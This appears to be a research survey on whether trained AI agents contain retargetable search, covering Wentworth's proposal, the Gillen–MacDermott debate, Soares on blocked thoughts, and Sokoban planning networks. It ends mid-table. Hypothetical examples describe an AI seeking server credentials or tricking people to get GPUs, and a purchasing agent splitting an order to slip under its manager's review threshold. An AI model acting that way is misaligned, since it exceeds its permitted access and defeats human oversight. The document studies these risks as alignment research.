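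If P = 100 and, purely for illustration, f(x) = x², then with two situations the best x is 1, and tuned habits supply 49.5 of the 50.5 bits the agent can apply in each. With ten situations, the best x is 5 and habits supply 7.5 bits. With twenty, the best x is 10, which uses up all the training and leaves nothing for habits. So the more varied the world an agent faces, the stronger the case for expecting a search inside it. Hubinger and colleagues also expect a penalty on a program's length to favor search, because a short path-finding program can replace a long list of turns. They expect a penalty on running time to favor habits worked out in advance.

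### Changing the target

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed in 2022 that developers find the search inside a trained network and give it a new target. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* sets out the idea under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". It relies on interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what goes on inside a network, and on two assumptions:

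- The network has an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as human values or what the user intends.
- The network has developed a retargetable search.

The developers then find the concept and the search, and aim the search at the concept. In the maze, they would replace "red thing" with "door" and change nothing else. According to Wentworth, the method's main advantage is that it removes the inner alignment problem completely, because developers set the target directly instead of hoping that training produces it.

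The first assumption depends on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many kinds of mind, including human ones, will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts. Wentworth's standard example, repeated in *The Plan* (2025), is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about how they are moving. Before long, only the gas's energy, volume and number of molecules help predict what it will do, and this would be as true for an alien or a superintelligence as for a human physicist.

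If a network lacks the concept its developers want, they have to define it using concepts the network does have. *alignment targets and the natural abstraction hypothesis* gives the example of a network that has no concept of a human but knows about feathers and walking on two legs. The developers could ask for living "featherless bipeds", but a plucked chicken would qualify, so they would have to add "not a chicken", and so on. One commenter on *The Plan* doubts that love and humor are natural concepts in the way a gas's energy is, since they may depend on having a mind built like a human one. Wentworth still held to the plan at the end of 2025.

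Wentworth also admits that developers would have to choose the right target and would probably have to reset it repeatedly during training, before a badly aimed system became dangerous. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

It may also be hard to tell whether an edit has worked. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied a task in which a model has to track a changing state. When training had supervised the intermediate steps, they could overwrite the model's stored value and the model applied the next operation to the new one, which is the kind of edit Wentworth needs. They then looked at activation steering, a common technique that changes a model's internal activity to push it toward a particular answer. In the two cases they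 tested, replacing the activity at a single layer produced less than 2% of the gain from replacing it through all the remaining layers. A model can therefore give the desired answer after an edit without computing from the state the edit was meant to install. Developers who retargeted a search would have to check that its intermediate steps had changed as well as its answer.

### Why a planner would reuse one search

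Wentworth argues for the second assumption in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, posted five days after the proposal. It defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any of a wide range of problems or goals and returns a plan that solves the problem or does well on the goal. People seem to have something like this. Wentworth describes a colleague whose job included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and moderating online debates. The colleague did most of these only once, so he can't have learned a separate routine for each.

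Even an agent with a single lifelong goal benefits from a planner that takes the goal as an input, because the planner can then also work on parts of a problem. Someone planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle might first work out how to get from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and then from Sacramento to Seattle. Each part is a route-finding problem like the original, with different endpoints. A planner that could only look for routes to Seattle could not plan the first part, while one that accepts any destination can call itself on both.

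Wentworth adds that training favors compact solutions. If a solution needs fewer of a network's parameters, more of them are free to vary, so training can arrive at it in more ways. A single reusable search needs fewer parameters than a separate search for every kind of subproblem.

This is a good reason to expect that a network that plans by dividing up problems can aim its search at many things. It doesn't establish that trained networks plan that way, or that such a network stores its overall goal in one place that developers could edit.

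### Do rules of thumb carry goals?

A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard method for finding the shortest route, keeps the goal and the rules of thumb apart. For each place n that it has found a way to reach, it calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the distance traveled so far and h(n) is an estimate of the distance still to go. The estimate is a heuristic, a rule of thumb for where to look first. A* always continues from the place with the lowest total. On a road map, the straight-line distance to the destination is a convenient heuristic.

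Suppose the program starts in Los Angeles and has found routes to Sacramento and Phoenix. The approximate distances in miles are:

| Place reached | Driven so far | Straight line to Seattle | Total for Seattle | Straight line to Houston | Total for Houston |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacramento | 385 | 605 | 990 | 1,610 | 1,995 |
| Phoenix | 370 | 1,105 | 1,475 | 1,015 | 1,385 |

The program continues from Sacramento if the destination is Seattle and from Phoenix if it is Houston. The cities it looks at depend on the goal, but the heuristic is the same in both cases and needs only the destination.

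Wentworth believes that most heuristics are like this. A general way to produce them is to ignore some of a problem's constraints, solve the easier problem, and use the answer as a guide to the full one. Ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance. A busy person can plan a meeting, a workout or a trip to the movies by first ignoring everything except time and looking for a gap in the calendar. That heuristic depends on how busy the person is, and hardly at all on what they want to do.

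But a program that has only ever driven to Seattle has no need to calculate distances to other places. It could store 605 for Sacramento and 1,105 for Phoenix. If someone changed its destination to Houston but not the stored numbers, it would still continue from Sacramento. Given enough time, it would find a route to Houston, though perhaps not the shortest one. With a tight time limit, it might stop while still looking at roads in Oregon. Part of this program's goal is in its heuristic, and changing the destination leaves that part in place.

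Another of Wentworth's commenters made a similar point about the chess program Stockfish. Its search could in principle serve any goal, but much of its strength comes from specialized rules for judging who is likely to win and from tables of solved endgames. Those rules and tables would be useless if the goal were to have as many pawns as possible. Heuristics can therefore contain goals, and they do when training has built the goal into them instead of leaving it as an input.

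### Who sets the target from moment to moment?

Rohin Shah thought Wentworth's proposal was an interesting baseline but preferred more complicated schemes. Many of these don't need the model to contain a retargetable search, and they can still be useful when interpretability tools are poor. For example, if two AI systems debate each other, one may be able to point out that the other is thinking about making pathogens, even if nobody can locate the other's goal. Wentworth agreed that these were the relevant points of disagreement.

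Shah doubted that powerful systems would contain such a search because it takes more computation than heuristics do. A model that can do 10^15 calculations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten plans, or even a million, but then the result depends mostly on which plans it came up with, and retargeting the search might not change that. This is close to Turner's view that values influence which plans an agent considers.

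Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be thinking of search as guessing and checking. He said that the route-finding algorithm A* doesn't generate complete routes and compare them, and that people don't plan that way either. Shah then said an AI might be one big search with a single permanent goal, but training would probably fill such a search with heuristics that suited only that goal. Or the AI might use search as a tool, with another part of the system choosing subgoals, turning them into problems and supplying heuristics. Shah said the major alignment work would then be in that other part.

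Wentworth had roughly the tool design in mind and largely agreed about what would be difficult. The hard part would be formulating the problem, and possibly also the subgoals and heuristics, though general methods might handle some of those. In Wentworth's terms, outer alignment would still be hard but inner alignment would be solved.

They also disagreed about whether an adult's search could be retargeted. Shah didn't expect it to be easy, even for someone who could read and edit the person's brain. Wentworth thought it would basically work, since people take on new tasks all the time. But he thought the edited person would be quite unlike a normal human, because they would pursue one target single-mindedly, while most people spend most of their time on familiar routines.

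Shah then asked whether developers would replace the part that retargets the search on the fly with a fixed concept such as "human values". If that didn't cripple the AI, Shah asked, why wouldn't training have already done the same, with "reward" as the fixed concept?

Wentworth answered that developers should retarget only the "outermost call", the search for a plan to achieve the overall goal. That search could still call itself on whatever subproblems it needed. In the driving example, developers would change Seattle to Houston, and the planner would itself generate the new subproblem of finding a route to Phoenix.

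Shah accepted that a trained system could plausibly work like this, and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would then fail, though he expected the details to raise further problems. He still expected real systems to be much more closely tuned to what they were trained on, with search playing a minor role. The two agreed that retargeting could work on a system with a clear outermost search, and that choosing the target would remain difficult. They disagreed about whether training would produce such a system.

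Wentworth's answer works best if the outermost goal controls what the subproblems leave out. Suppose developers set a purchasing agent's outermost goal to serving the company without hurting anyone. The agent then runs its search on the subproblem "find the cheapest solvent", which doesn't mention anyone who might be hurt. The new goal protects people only if the agent chooses to think about them, either by including them in the subproblem or by checking the result for harm afterwards.

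After OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the o-series, another commenter argued that they had undermined Shah's objection, because developers were now running large amounts of search when a model was used and could redirect it by changing the prompt or whatever judged the answers. Shah agreed that such systems are easy to redirect, but replied that getting better results from longer thinking is very different from having an explicitly represented goal that developers could replace. If changing the prompt were enough to control even a superintelligence, there would have been no serious alignment problem for Wentworth's method to solve.

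### If utility comes first

Classical metareasoning supports the rival view with a more abstract argument. The value-of-computation formula starts from the agent's utility function U. Given U, the agent's beliefs b and the costs c of the computations available to it, the best deliberation policy π* follows:

π* = argmax_π V(π | U, b, c)

Here V is the value of a policy, net of the cost of thinking. Someone who knows U, b and c can work out an ideal agent's π*, apart from ties, so they would learn nothing new about its goals by observing that policy. But someone who knows only π* can't always work out U. In the earlier example of the harm check, every weight on harm from 0.4 upward gave the check the same value, so π* can't be used to tell those weights apart.

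This argument is correct for an agent that derives its policy from its current goal, but a trained network may not do this. Its habits of thought come from what was rewarded in training, and they can stay the same when its circumstances or target change. Even where the argument holds, an overseer usually doesn't know U, and incomplete evidence about it is still useful.

Suppose an agent faces the earlier choice between the risky plan X and the safe plan Y. It learned its habits when it gave harm no weight, so it never considers whether a plan might hurt anyone. Developers then change its weight on harm from 0 to 1. If the possibility of harm still doesn't occur to it, it rates X at 10 and chooses it. By its new standards, X is worth only 5. Y would have given it 8, and checking for harm first would have given it 8.8, after subtracting 1 for the check. The developers have corrected the goal,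 but the old habit prevents the correction from having any effect.

The opposite can also happen. If training rewarded an agent for asking who might get hurt, it may keep asking after its goal has changed, but ignore the answer. An overseer who read only its questions would judge it too favorably.

### Why not just check the plan?

An overseer could avoid these difficulties by judging the finished plan. Wentworth's definition of search suggests this approach, because under it a search works if carrying out its plan would solve the problem. The route from Los Angeles to Seattle is good if it is short and the roads are open, however the driver found it. Checking a plan can be much easier than producing one, and it doesn't require a theory of where goals are or tools that can find a search inside a network. It also works for an agent that runs on habit and has no explicit goal.

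The check is limited by what the reviewer knows about the consequences. In the purchasing example, a contract with the supplier that dumps its waste needn't mention the river, so a reviewer who reads only the contract has to think to ask about waste. The agent's search can also exploit the reviewer's mistakes. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand, at random, and the agent can predict the verdicts. If the agent searches through a thousand harmful plans, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one that will pass. The reviewer sees only that plan, which looks fine, and can't tell how many others the agent discarded because the reviewer would have rejected them.

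A reviewer who judges a plan correctly has still judged only that plan. The plan can be acceptable even if the agent overlooked a far better one, and two agents with different goals can submit the same plan. To find out what an agent ignored, the reviewer has to repeat part of the search or look at a record of what the agent considered.

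## Can a capable agent leave some options unsearched?

Someone working in a café can see a wallet on the next table and know how to take it, yet never consider doing so. If AI systems can also leave options unconsidered, and still do so as they grow more capable, developers could make a system safer by shaping what it thinks about, even if its goal is slightly wrong. But if greater capability eventually leads a system to search everything it knows for ways to achieve its goal, getting the goal right matters more.

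In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott debated which of these to expect. Their main example is an AI that spends six months on a machine learning research project and runs short of computing power. It has the skills to break into a server and take over more GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on. The question is whether it would consider doing so.

### Three reasons to leave a server alone

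Both agreed that the AI would need to plan toward goals to some extent. It would have to choose an objective, divide it into parts, test its ideas and revise them. MacDermott thought it could do all this and still see no reason to hack anything.

Gillen first took this to mean a planner with a rule against certain strategies, such as a blacklist of every way to get more GPUs. Gillen thought such an AI could exist and stay that way, but that giving it the right rules would be about as hard as giving it the right goal. MacDermott instead meant an AI that learned research by imitating people. It might combine their tactics in new ways, but if taking over servers wasn't among those tactics, "it just wouldn't think to do it".

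The AI might also think of the server and decide against it, perhaps because it expects to get caught. A little notation separates these cases. Suppose the agent chooses

a* = argmax U(a), over every a that is in G and not in F

where G is the set of options it generates while planning, F is the set its rules forbid, and U(a) is how highly it rates option a. Hacking the server can then go unused for three reasons:

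- **Never generated.** Hacking is not in G, so the agent never rates it.
- **Generated and dropped.** Hacking is in G, but the agent prefers something else or abandons the idea early, as Turner's diamond AI does with thoughts it expects to mislead it.
- **Forbidden by rule.** Hacking is in F, so the agent rejects it however useful it would be.

The server is equally safe in all three cases until something changes. An agent that dropped the idea may return to it when a deadline approaches. An agent that never had the idea may get it from a log file that mentions idle GPUs. A rule would still protect the server in both situations, but only from the actions it covers.

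### Does skill at research close the gap?

MacDermott argued that how much a system knows and how widely it plans are separate. An AI might choose chess moves by looking ahead but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard, without considering their effect. Similarly, it could understand very well how to take over GPUs without ever using that knowledge when it plans. MacDermott imagined developers taking a model with broad knowledge and training it further to do research. The model would pick up some strategies the developers disliked, and they would catch only some of these. It might even invent strategies without ever searching through everything it knows.

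Gillen accepted the distinction for less capable systems but expected it to fade. Researchers constantly have to notice that they lack some knowledge, obtain it and use it in their plans. An AI that makes original discoveries must have learned this habit across thousands of different situations. It would be strange if the habit failed only when the missing knowledge was how to get more computing power.

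Gillen also described the steps the AI might take. It realizes that it needs more GPUs, looks for sources and finds some on a server. It then tries different ways to get in, such as searching for login details, asking people for access or tricking them into giving it. If nothing works, it looks elsewhere or finds a way to manage without more GPUs. Gillen claimed that any truly original six-month project would contain more than ten steps that were less like the AI's training data than this example, and MacDermott had no refutation.

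MacDermott objected that a model can't retrieve all its knowledge equally easily. Some language models can name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, a failure that researchers call the reversal curse. Training such a model to act as an agent might leave many gaps of this kind. Gillen agreed that some knowledge is hard to retrieve, but said that the habits for retrieving it work for any subject. Someone who can't remember a fact can think of 100 related things, or of places where the answer might be written down.

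Even a rare thought is likely to come up eventually. Suppose each obstacle in the AI's work has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing the server to mind, independently of the others. The chance that it comes up at least once is about 5% over 50 obstacles and about 95% over 3,000. Developers who tested the AI on short projects could easily conclude that it never thinks of the server.

But Gillen's argument is mostly about which options the AI generates, and less about which it chooses. Gillen's own list includes asking people for access, as a conscientious researcher would. An AI that thinks of using the server might email the server's owner to ask. So the argument is a good reason not to rely on the AI never thinking of theft, but a much weaker reason to expect it to steal.

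### Stored habits and fresh planning

The two also disagreed about what makes a system capable. Gillen described a range of programs, from one that repeats a memorized series of actions to one that works out every action afresh by reasoning backward from a target outcome. Programs in between have memorized general patterns and can apply them in new situations. Gillen expected an AI capable of research to be closer to the planning end.

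MacDermott expected a more capable system to rely more on what it had memorized, because training would have stored the results of more useful computation in it. A chess program that has learned to evaluate positions very well plays better than one that uses a few handwritten rules. It also looks more purposeful, though both may search in the same way.

Gillen replied that stored habits help least when an obstacle is new. Gillen had in mind language models from around the time of OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, which could fail on easy versions of well-known riddles because they gave the familiar answer. Gillen thought a system that could get around new obstacles would have to be a planner, even if a messy one built out of habits. MacDermott suspected that the same sort of habits, better executed, might be enough. This made little difference to Gillen, who would call any process with that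 ability a planner. To recognize a planner, an observer would have to know the agent's history, to rule out mere repetition, and watch it overcome many different new obstacles.

MacDermott then proposed three thought experiments to show that training can change which strategies a model considers without changing its goal.

In the simplest case, developers train a model to output only "blah" whenever its prompt contains "blah". MacDermott was more than 80% confident that the model would usually learn a shortcut for those prompts instead of searching for ways to say "blah". Gillen pointed out that the model might also become an agent that finds the word beautiful or fears punishment for leaving it out. He eventually agreed with MacDermott about this example because "blah" is a single token.

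In the next example, developers train a model never to use the letter "g" in its chain of thought. MacDermott expected the model to work around the restriction but still use somewhat different strategies, perhaps neglecting techniques with names like "graph aggregation". Gillen agreed for problems with many solutions. But if a problem has only one, Gillen argued, a model that misses it because of the restriction loses reward, so training would teach the model to find that solution anyway.

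MacDermott predicted that a model rewarded for doing research in the style of Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, would overlook some effective strategies that another model would pursue. Gillen thought this was too specific a guess about how a future AI would work inside. The training might change the model's preferences, the range of ideas it considers or the way its memory works, or it might add hundreds of small biases. Each of these changes could carry over differently to new situations.

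Gillen's point about the letter "g" suggests which gaps can survive training. Training removes a gap only if the gap reduces the model's reward. An AI that always had enough computing power in training would have gained no reward by thinking about other people's servers, so its failure to consider them might remain. The AI could face its first serious shortage after release, with only its general habits to guide it.

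The dialogue is unfinished. Gillen granted that training can make an AI's behavior depend on things other than its goals, but he expected the AI's general drive to solve problems to override them often. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* is closer to MacDermott's position. It argues that two common accounts of how AI might seize power assume this kind of planning, and it finds the arguments for that assumption unconvincing.

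### When an agent notices its own blind spot

Gillen's last argument is that a capable agent can discover gaps in its own thinking, so a restriction on thinking lasts only if the agent has a reason to keep it. After six months of research and of reading other people's work, the Schmidhuber-like model might notice that it rarely has certain kinds of ideas. It could then deliberately try to think more widely, or ask others how they come up with their ideas. If training had made its style of thinking part of its goal, the model might keep that style even after learning that it hurt its research.

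Developers might try to prevent such discoveries. One commenter on *Context-dependent consequentialism* suggested, on MacDermott's behalf, training a model on examples of not reflecting, even where reflection would obviously be useful. This might make the model slightly less capable and much safer. Another commenter hoped that AI systems would be unreflective by default because people often are, and gave the example of an accountant who works for the Nazis for 40 years and thinks only about the accounts.

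The reply was that difficult work doesn't allow this. Someone working on a hard problem will sometimes fail and have to reconsider their whole strategy. The commenter conceded that the accountant was a weak example, but thought developers might still block reflection above a certain level. The AI could then ask whether an experiment was worth continuing, but not whether the project was. The response was that such a block might be possible, but developers couldn't expect ordinary training to create one that held. It would still have to work after the AI had spent six months on a seemingly impossible problem, even though it was getting in the way of the solution.

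Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, looked for early signs of this problem in language models. An agent that is stuck has to step back and ask whether its approach is still worth pursuing. That habit could also lead it to reconsider priorities its developers hoped it would leave alone. The study found that more capable models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 era stepped back more readily and had less stable preferences. Those models are now old, and *LLM AGI may reason about its goals* (2025) notes that the tests covered only moves from a subgoal to the goal above it, not how a model reasons about its highest goals.

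An AI that noticed it never thinks about other people's servers might still be unable to change this, or not want to. A commenter on that post observes that people can understand why they get thirsty, and even wish they didn't, without becoming any less thirsty. The post's author replies that hunger strikers do adopt a goal that overrides their appetite, and some die for it.

An earlier post, also called *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, tentatively favors relying on alignment that holds only while an AI does not re-examine its values. The alternative is to give the AI values that would survive re-examination. But the AI might then resist later attempts to change those values, so developers would have to get them almost exactly right beforehand.

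### Blocking a thought without blocking its result

Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, argues that blocking a dangerous thought may fail even if the block works perfectly. Suppose developers train an AI so that any thought of deceiving its overseers stops immediately. If deception would help the AI reach its goals, it would still help when the AI can't think about it. The AI also has many general habits, such as looking into delays and simplifying or restating problems. None of these habits is deceptive, and the AI would be much less useful without them, but together they can still lead to a plan that has the benefits of deception.

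A purchasing agent trained never to think about avoiding its manager's review could still avoid that review without thinking about the manager. It notices that orders above $50,000 take a week longer than smaller ones, but its training stops it from considering why. It has a $90,000 order to place and a general habit of reducing delays, so it splits the order into two of $45,000. The manager, who reviews everything above $50,000, sees neither.

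In Soares's account, the AI may then notice that some lines of thought keep breaking off, investigate this as it would any other fault, and discover the block. Soares says his detailed story of how this might happen is unlikely, but he expects any set of thinking tools powerful enough for difficult science to have some weakness of this kind. He also warns that success with a less capable AI proves little, since such an AI may not yet have the habits that lead around the block.

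Soares sees two possible solutions. Developers could build an AI with goals that deception wouldn't serve, so that it could think freely about deception and conclude that it shouldn't deceive anyone. Or they could make sure that its habits never combine in the wrong way, which he thinks would require a far deeper understanding of its thinking than penalizing deceptive behavior does.

Steven Byrnes replied that the AI in Soares's story was bound to fail because it used its intelligence only for its scientific task, not for being honest. An AI that also wanted to be honest would look for ways its plans might mislead people, and be pleased to find and fix them. Another commenter doubted that punishing deceptive thoughts would make an AI want to be honest. It might only make the AI flinch from those thoughts, and the AI would come to regard the flinches as obstacles to its work.

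Byrnes agreed that this could happen but not that it had to. An agent can want two things that compete for its time without having a reason to give up either. Byrnes's example is an agent that tries to maximize log(A) + log(B). If A is its hours of research, B is its hours of honest communication, and it has ten hours in all, its best choice is five of each, which scores 3.22. A split of nine and one scores 2.20, and the score falls without limit as either approaches zero. Such an agent wouldn't want to remove its concern for honesty, although the formula doesn't show how to train one.

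Byrnes thought that punishing an AI for deception could make it as reluctant to check its plans for deception as people are to look for their own mistakes. Byrnes therefore suggested rewarding the AI for acting well instead, but did not claim to know a reliable method.

Another commenter imagined business owners with moral rules they won't break. Someone suggests turning their problem into an abstract puzzle, letting a computer solve it and hiring contractors to carry out whatever it recommends. A colleague objects that this is just a way around the rules. An AI could raise the same objection to its own methods. One response was that a check this thorough would have to use all the AI's intelligence and improve along with it. Getting an AI to do that may be as hard as giving it any other goal.

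Another reply was that deception depends partly on what happens to the person deceived, so an AI can treat it as a bad consequence and avoid it by ordinary planning. This would help with the split order, which a block on thoughts about the manager can't catch. The agent can catch it by asking "Will the manager still see this purchase?", however it arrived at the plan. If Soares is right, developers gain more from an agent that reliably asks such questions than from one that can't have certain thoughts.

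### How to tell the cases apart

MacDermott suggested a small experiment to test where a restriction is located. Researchers would train a model to carry out a complicated procedure, then train it on the "blah" task, and use interpretability tools to check whether it had modified the procedure or learned to bypass it.

A test of the research AI could use a simulated company network, so that a break-in would do no harm. Researchers would first question the model separately, to confirm that it knows how to gain access to a server. They would then give it a project with too little computing power, put idle GPUs on another team's server, and tell it that it may use only its own machines. Finally, they would change the situation in one respect at a time. The three explanations predict different results:

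| Why the model leaves the server alone | Signs of the idea beforehand | Effect of a neutral mention of the server | Effect of a larger reward for finishing | Effect of permission to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never generated | None | May start using it | Little, unless the model searches more widely | About the same as a mention |
| Generated and dropped | Present | Little | May start using it | Depends on why it dropped the idea |
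| Forbidden by rule | Possibly present, along with the rule | None | None | Starts using it |

The neutral mention could be a line in a list of the company's machines. Permission also draws attention to the server, so without the neutral mention researchers couldn't tell a model that was obeying a rule from one that had never thought of using the server. They would also have to look for signs of the idea inside the network, since a model can consider an option without writing it down. A rule might suppress the idea before it forms, which would leave no signs before the neutral mention. In that case, the model should still refuse to use the server after the mention.

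Two further variations would test the larger arguments. In the first, researchers would make more and more of the model's other approaches fail. If Gillen is right, the model should consider the server more often as the failures accumulate. If MacDermott is right, the model might overcome other equally unfamiliar obstacles and still not think of the server. In the second, researchers would describe the network as an abstract puzzle about moving between connected points, some of them off limits. A model would have the weakness Soares describes if it leaves the server alone in the ordinary version but crosses the forbidden points in the puzzle and then carries out that solution on the network.

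## Do trained networks learn when to think?

Most of the agents discussed so far are hypothetical. An AI's goals can show in its deliberation policy only if training produces such a policy and researchers can find it. The best-studied case is a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. It learned to plan and to pause before acting without being programmed to do either.

### A game where mistakes are permanent

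In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares on a grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one pushed into a corner stays there, and a single careless push can make a level impossible. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and an open area of at most eight by eight squares.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) designed the network in *An investigation of model-free planning*. They built in no planning method, so the network had to learn one through ordinary reinforcement learning. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It also keeps its internal activity from one move to the next, so it can continue working on a plan while it walks. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a copy on 900,000 levels. The copy lost 0.1 points per move, gained 1 for each box it pushed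 onto a target, lost 1 for each box it pushed off, and gained 10 for finishing the level.

The test of whether the network plans used probes, simple classifiers trained to predict something from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted which way the network would next push a box from there. It was over 90% accurate for pushes 50 moves ahead.

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also edited the network's activity to make the probe predict a different direction. The network then pushed the box in the new direction 49% of the time. It often did not make the push when doing so would have trapped the box. The figure was 82.5% when the researchers tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious trap. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung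 and colleagues, 2025) also found a plan that influences the moves of a network with the same design.

### Walking in circles

Guez and colleagues had noticed that the network solves more levels if it gets extra time at the start, seeing the same position several times while the game ignores its moves. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six of these extra steps raise the solve rate by 4.7%. Their follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), reports the same gain from showing the network the first position ten times. The extra time mostly prevents early mistakes. On levels that the network solves only with extra time, it puts the first box on a target about four moves too early when it doesn't get that time.

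In normal play the network sometimes takes extra time by itself. It walks in a circle without touching a box and ends up where it started. The 2024 study recorded 13,702 of these circles on levels of medium difficulty, most of which began within the first five moves. They could have been mere mistakes, but several results suggest that most of them give the network time to plan:

- The network's plan is worse than usual when a circle begins. The probe's score for predicting later box moves was 51% at that point, compared with 68% at the same stage of other levels. The score then rose about 60% faster per move during circles than at other times.
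- When the researchers gave the network six free steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared.
- When they replaced a circle with the same number of free steps, the network usually went on to play as it would have after the circle. In at least 60% of levels its next 30 moves were identical.
- They retrained the network with the option of standing still, at a lower cost than moving. The cheaper this was, the more often the network stood still instead of walking, while the total time it spent on pauses of both kinds stayed about the same.

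Training rewards these pauses even though every move subtracts points. A circle of four moves loses 0.4 points, and finishing a level earns 10. Ignoring the discount that training applies to later rewards, the circle is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than 4 percentage points. This is the value of computation from the first section, but the network doesn't have to calculate it because training strengthens pausing where it has led to higher scores.

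Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, work out when this should happen. Their agent can choose an ordinary action or a "thought action", which earns nothing and changes only the agent's internal state. Each step multiplies the value of later rewards by a discount γ. If the agent currently acts at once in some situation, training will make it think first only if

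γ · v(s, τ′) > q(s, τ, a) for every ordinary action a

Here s is the state of the world, and τ and τ′ are the agent's internal states before and after the thought. The left side is the discounted reward the agent expects if it thinks first, and the right side is the reward it expects if it takes action a immediately. With γ = 0.9, thinking has to raise the expected reward by more than 11%. It can do so only if the agent already has a better way of behaving and the thought switches it to that behavior.

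They also prove that the best possible policy in their model never thinks, because an agent that already knows the best action everywhere would only lose time by thinking. In their example, an agent walks along a row of ten squares to a goal. It first learns to think and then walk, later stops thinking near the goal, and eventually doesn't think at all.

The Sokoban network followed part of this pattern. The benefit of extra time appeared early in training, then slowly shrank on medium levels and leveled off on hard ones. An agent may therefore stop thinking about something because it has become good at it, which is another reason not to treat a missing thought as a sign of indifference.

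### How the network builds a plan

In the follow-up study, Taufeeque and colleagues explained much of what happens during a pause. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for each square of the board. They found that 59 of these channels hold the plan. A high number in a "box right" channel, for example, means the network plans to push a box right from that square. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead, so the network can plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions at different times. When the researchers erased what the 59 channels had stored from earlier moves, the solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37.

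The network builds a path from both ends. It first marks a few squares next to each box and each target. Its learned weights then extend these marks square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until they meet. Walls produce negative numbers, which the same weights pass back along the path, so a route that runs into a wall fades and another can grow in its place. Two competing routes for a box suppress each other until only the stronger is left. In one test, the researchers forced the numbers at a wall to be positive, and the network planned a route through the wall. They found the same main structures in four more networks they trained from different random starting points.

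### Does the network have a separate goal?

The follow-up study calls the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning its search has an objective of its own. FAR AI, the research organization behind both studies, released the network so others could use it to study inner alignment.

The 2024 study found no sign that the network compared the values of several plans, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search in that sense. The follow-up did find competing routes in the channels, and argues that the strength of their activity works somewhat like a score. Targets strengthen activity along the paths that lead to them, and obstacles weaken it along the paths they block.

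This score differs from the training reward, which deducts 0.1 points per move and so favors short routes. The numbers in the channels don't reflect a route's length. The network usually takes the shorter route because paths grow at a limited speed and the shorter one tends to connect first.

To show this, the researchers built a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They put both routes into the network's memory, each two squares short of complete, and the network chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short of complete and the shorter one was two short, the network chose the shorter one.

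Both views of where goals sit are partly right about this network. Its aim of getting boxes to targets has a fairly clear location, because its backward paths begin at the targets. But its preference for finishing quickly exists only in how the search runs, not in the target or the score. Moving the target, as Wentworth proposes for retargetable search, would therefore leave that preference in place.

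### Does it have a separate rule for pausing?

The network's behavior clearly follows some rule about when to pause, but neither study located a component that applies it. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether the network was walking in a circle. It scored 31%, compared with 12.8% for a probe that always answered "yes". They took this as a sign that the network doesn't represent that it is pausing. The network also doesn't need a switch to start planning, because the weights that extend its paths run before every move. The follow-up also couldn't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, which is closer to choosing what to think about.

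The network may walk in circles because its plan hasn't settled. In a test level with two equally good routes, it took three steps to the right, came back and went left. When the researchers edited its activity to favor one route, it took that route without turning back. If ordinary circles arise this way, the rule for pausing is a side effect of how plans compete, and training kept it because it was useful. In that case, researchers couldn't remove or replace the rule without changing how the network plans. But a single artificial level is weak evidence for this.

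In either case, a pause shows that the network doesn't yet have a good plan, usually because the level is hard. It is poor evidence of the plan's goal, because a network rewarded for pushing boxes into corners would presumably also pause when it couldn't find a route. Walking in circles is also an unreliable sign of difficulty, because the network does this until time runs out when it has made a level impossible.

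### Rewarding right answers brings back thinking

Language models can also learn to think more without being rewarded for it. Some, including the Qwen3 family, have two modes. In thinking mode, the model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. In the other mode, the prompt already contains an empty, closed reasoning block, so the model goes straight to its answer.

In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on math problems in non-thinking mode, rewarding them only for correct final answers. They then tested the models, still in non-thinking mode, on 90 problems from the AIME, a difficult high-school competition. The largest model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. Its answers also became more similar to those it gives in thinking mode, where it scores 74%.

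They measured the change inside each model by having it read a fixed set of answers and averaging its activity at a middle layer. Because the text never varied, any difference had to come from the mode or from the training:

v = h(original, thinking) − h(original, non-thinking)

δ = h(trained, non-thinking) − h(original, non-thinking)

α = (δ · v) / (v · v)

Here h is the average activity, v is the difference between the original model's two modes, and δ is the change that training produced. The value of α is 0 if training hasn't moved the model toward thinking mode, and 1 if it has moved the model in that direction by the full distance between the modes.

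| Model size (parameters) | Answer length in tokens, before and after | Words such as "wait" per answer, before and after | Shift toward thinking mode (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
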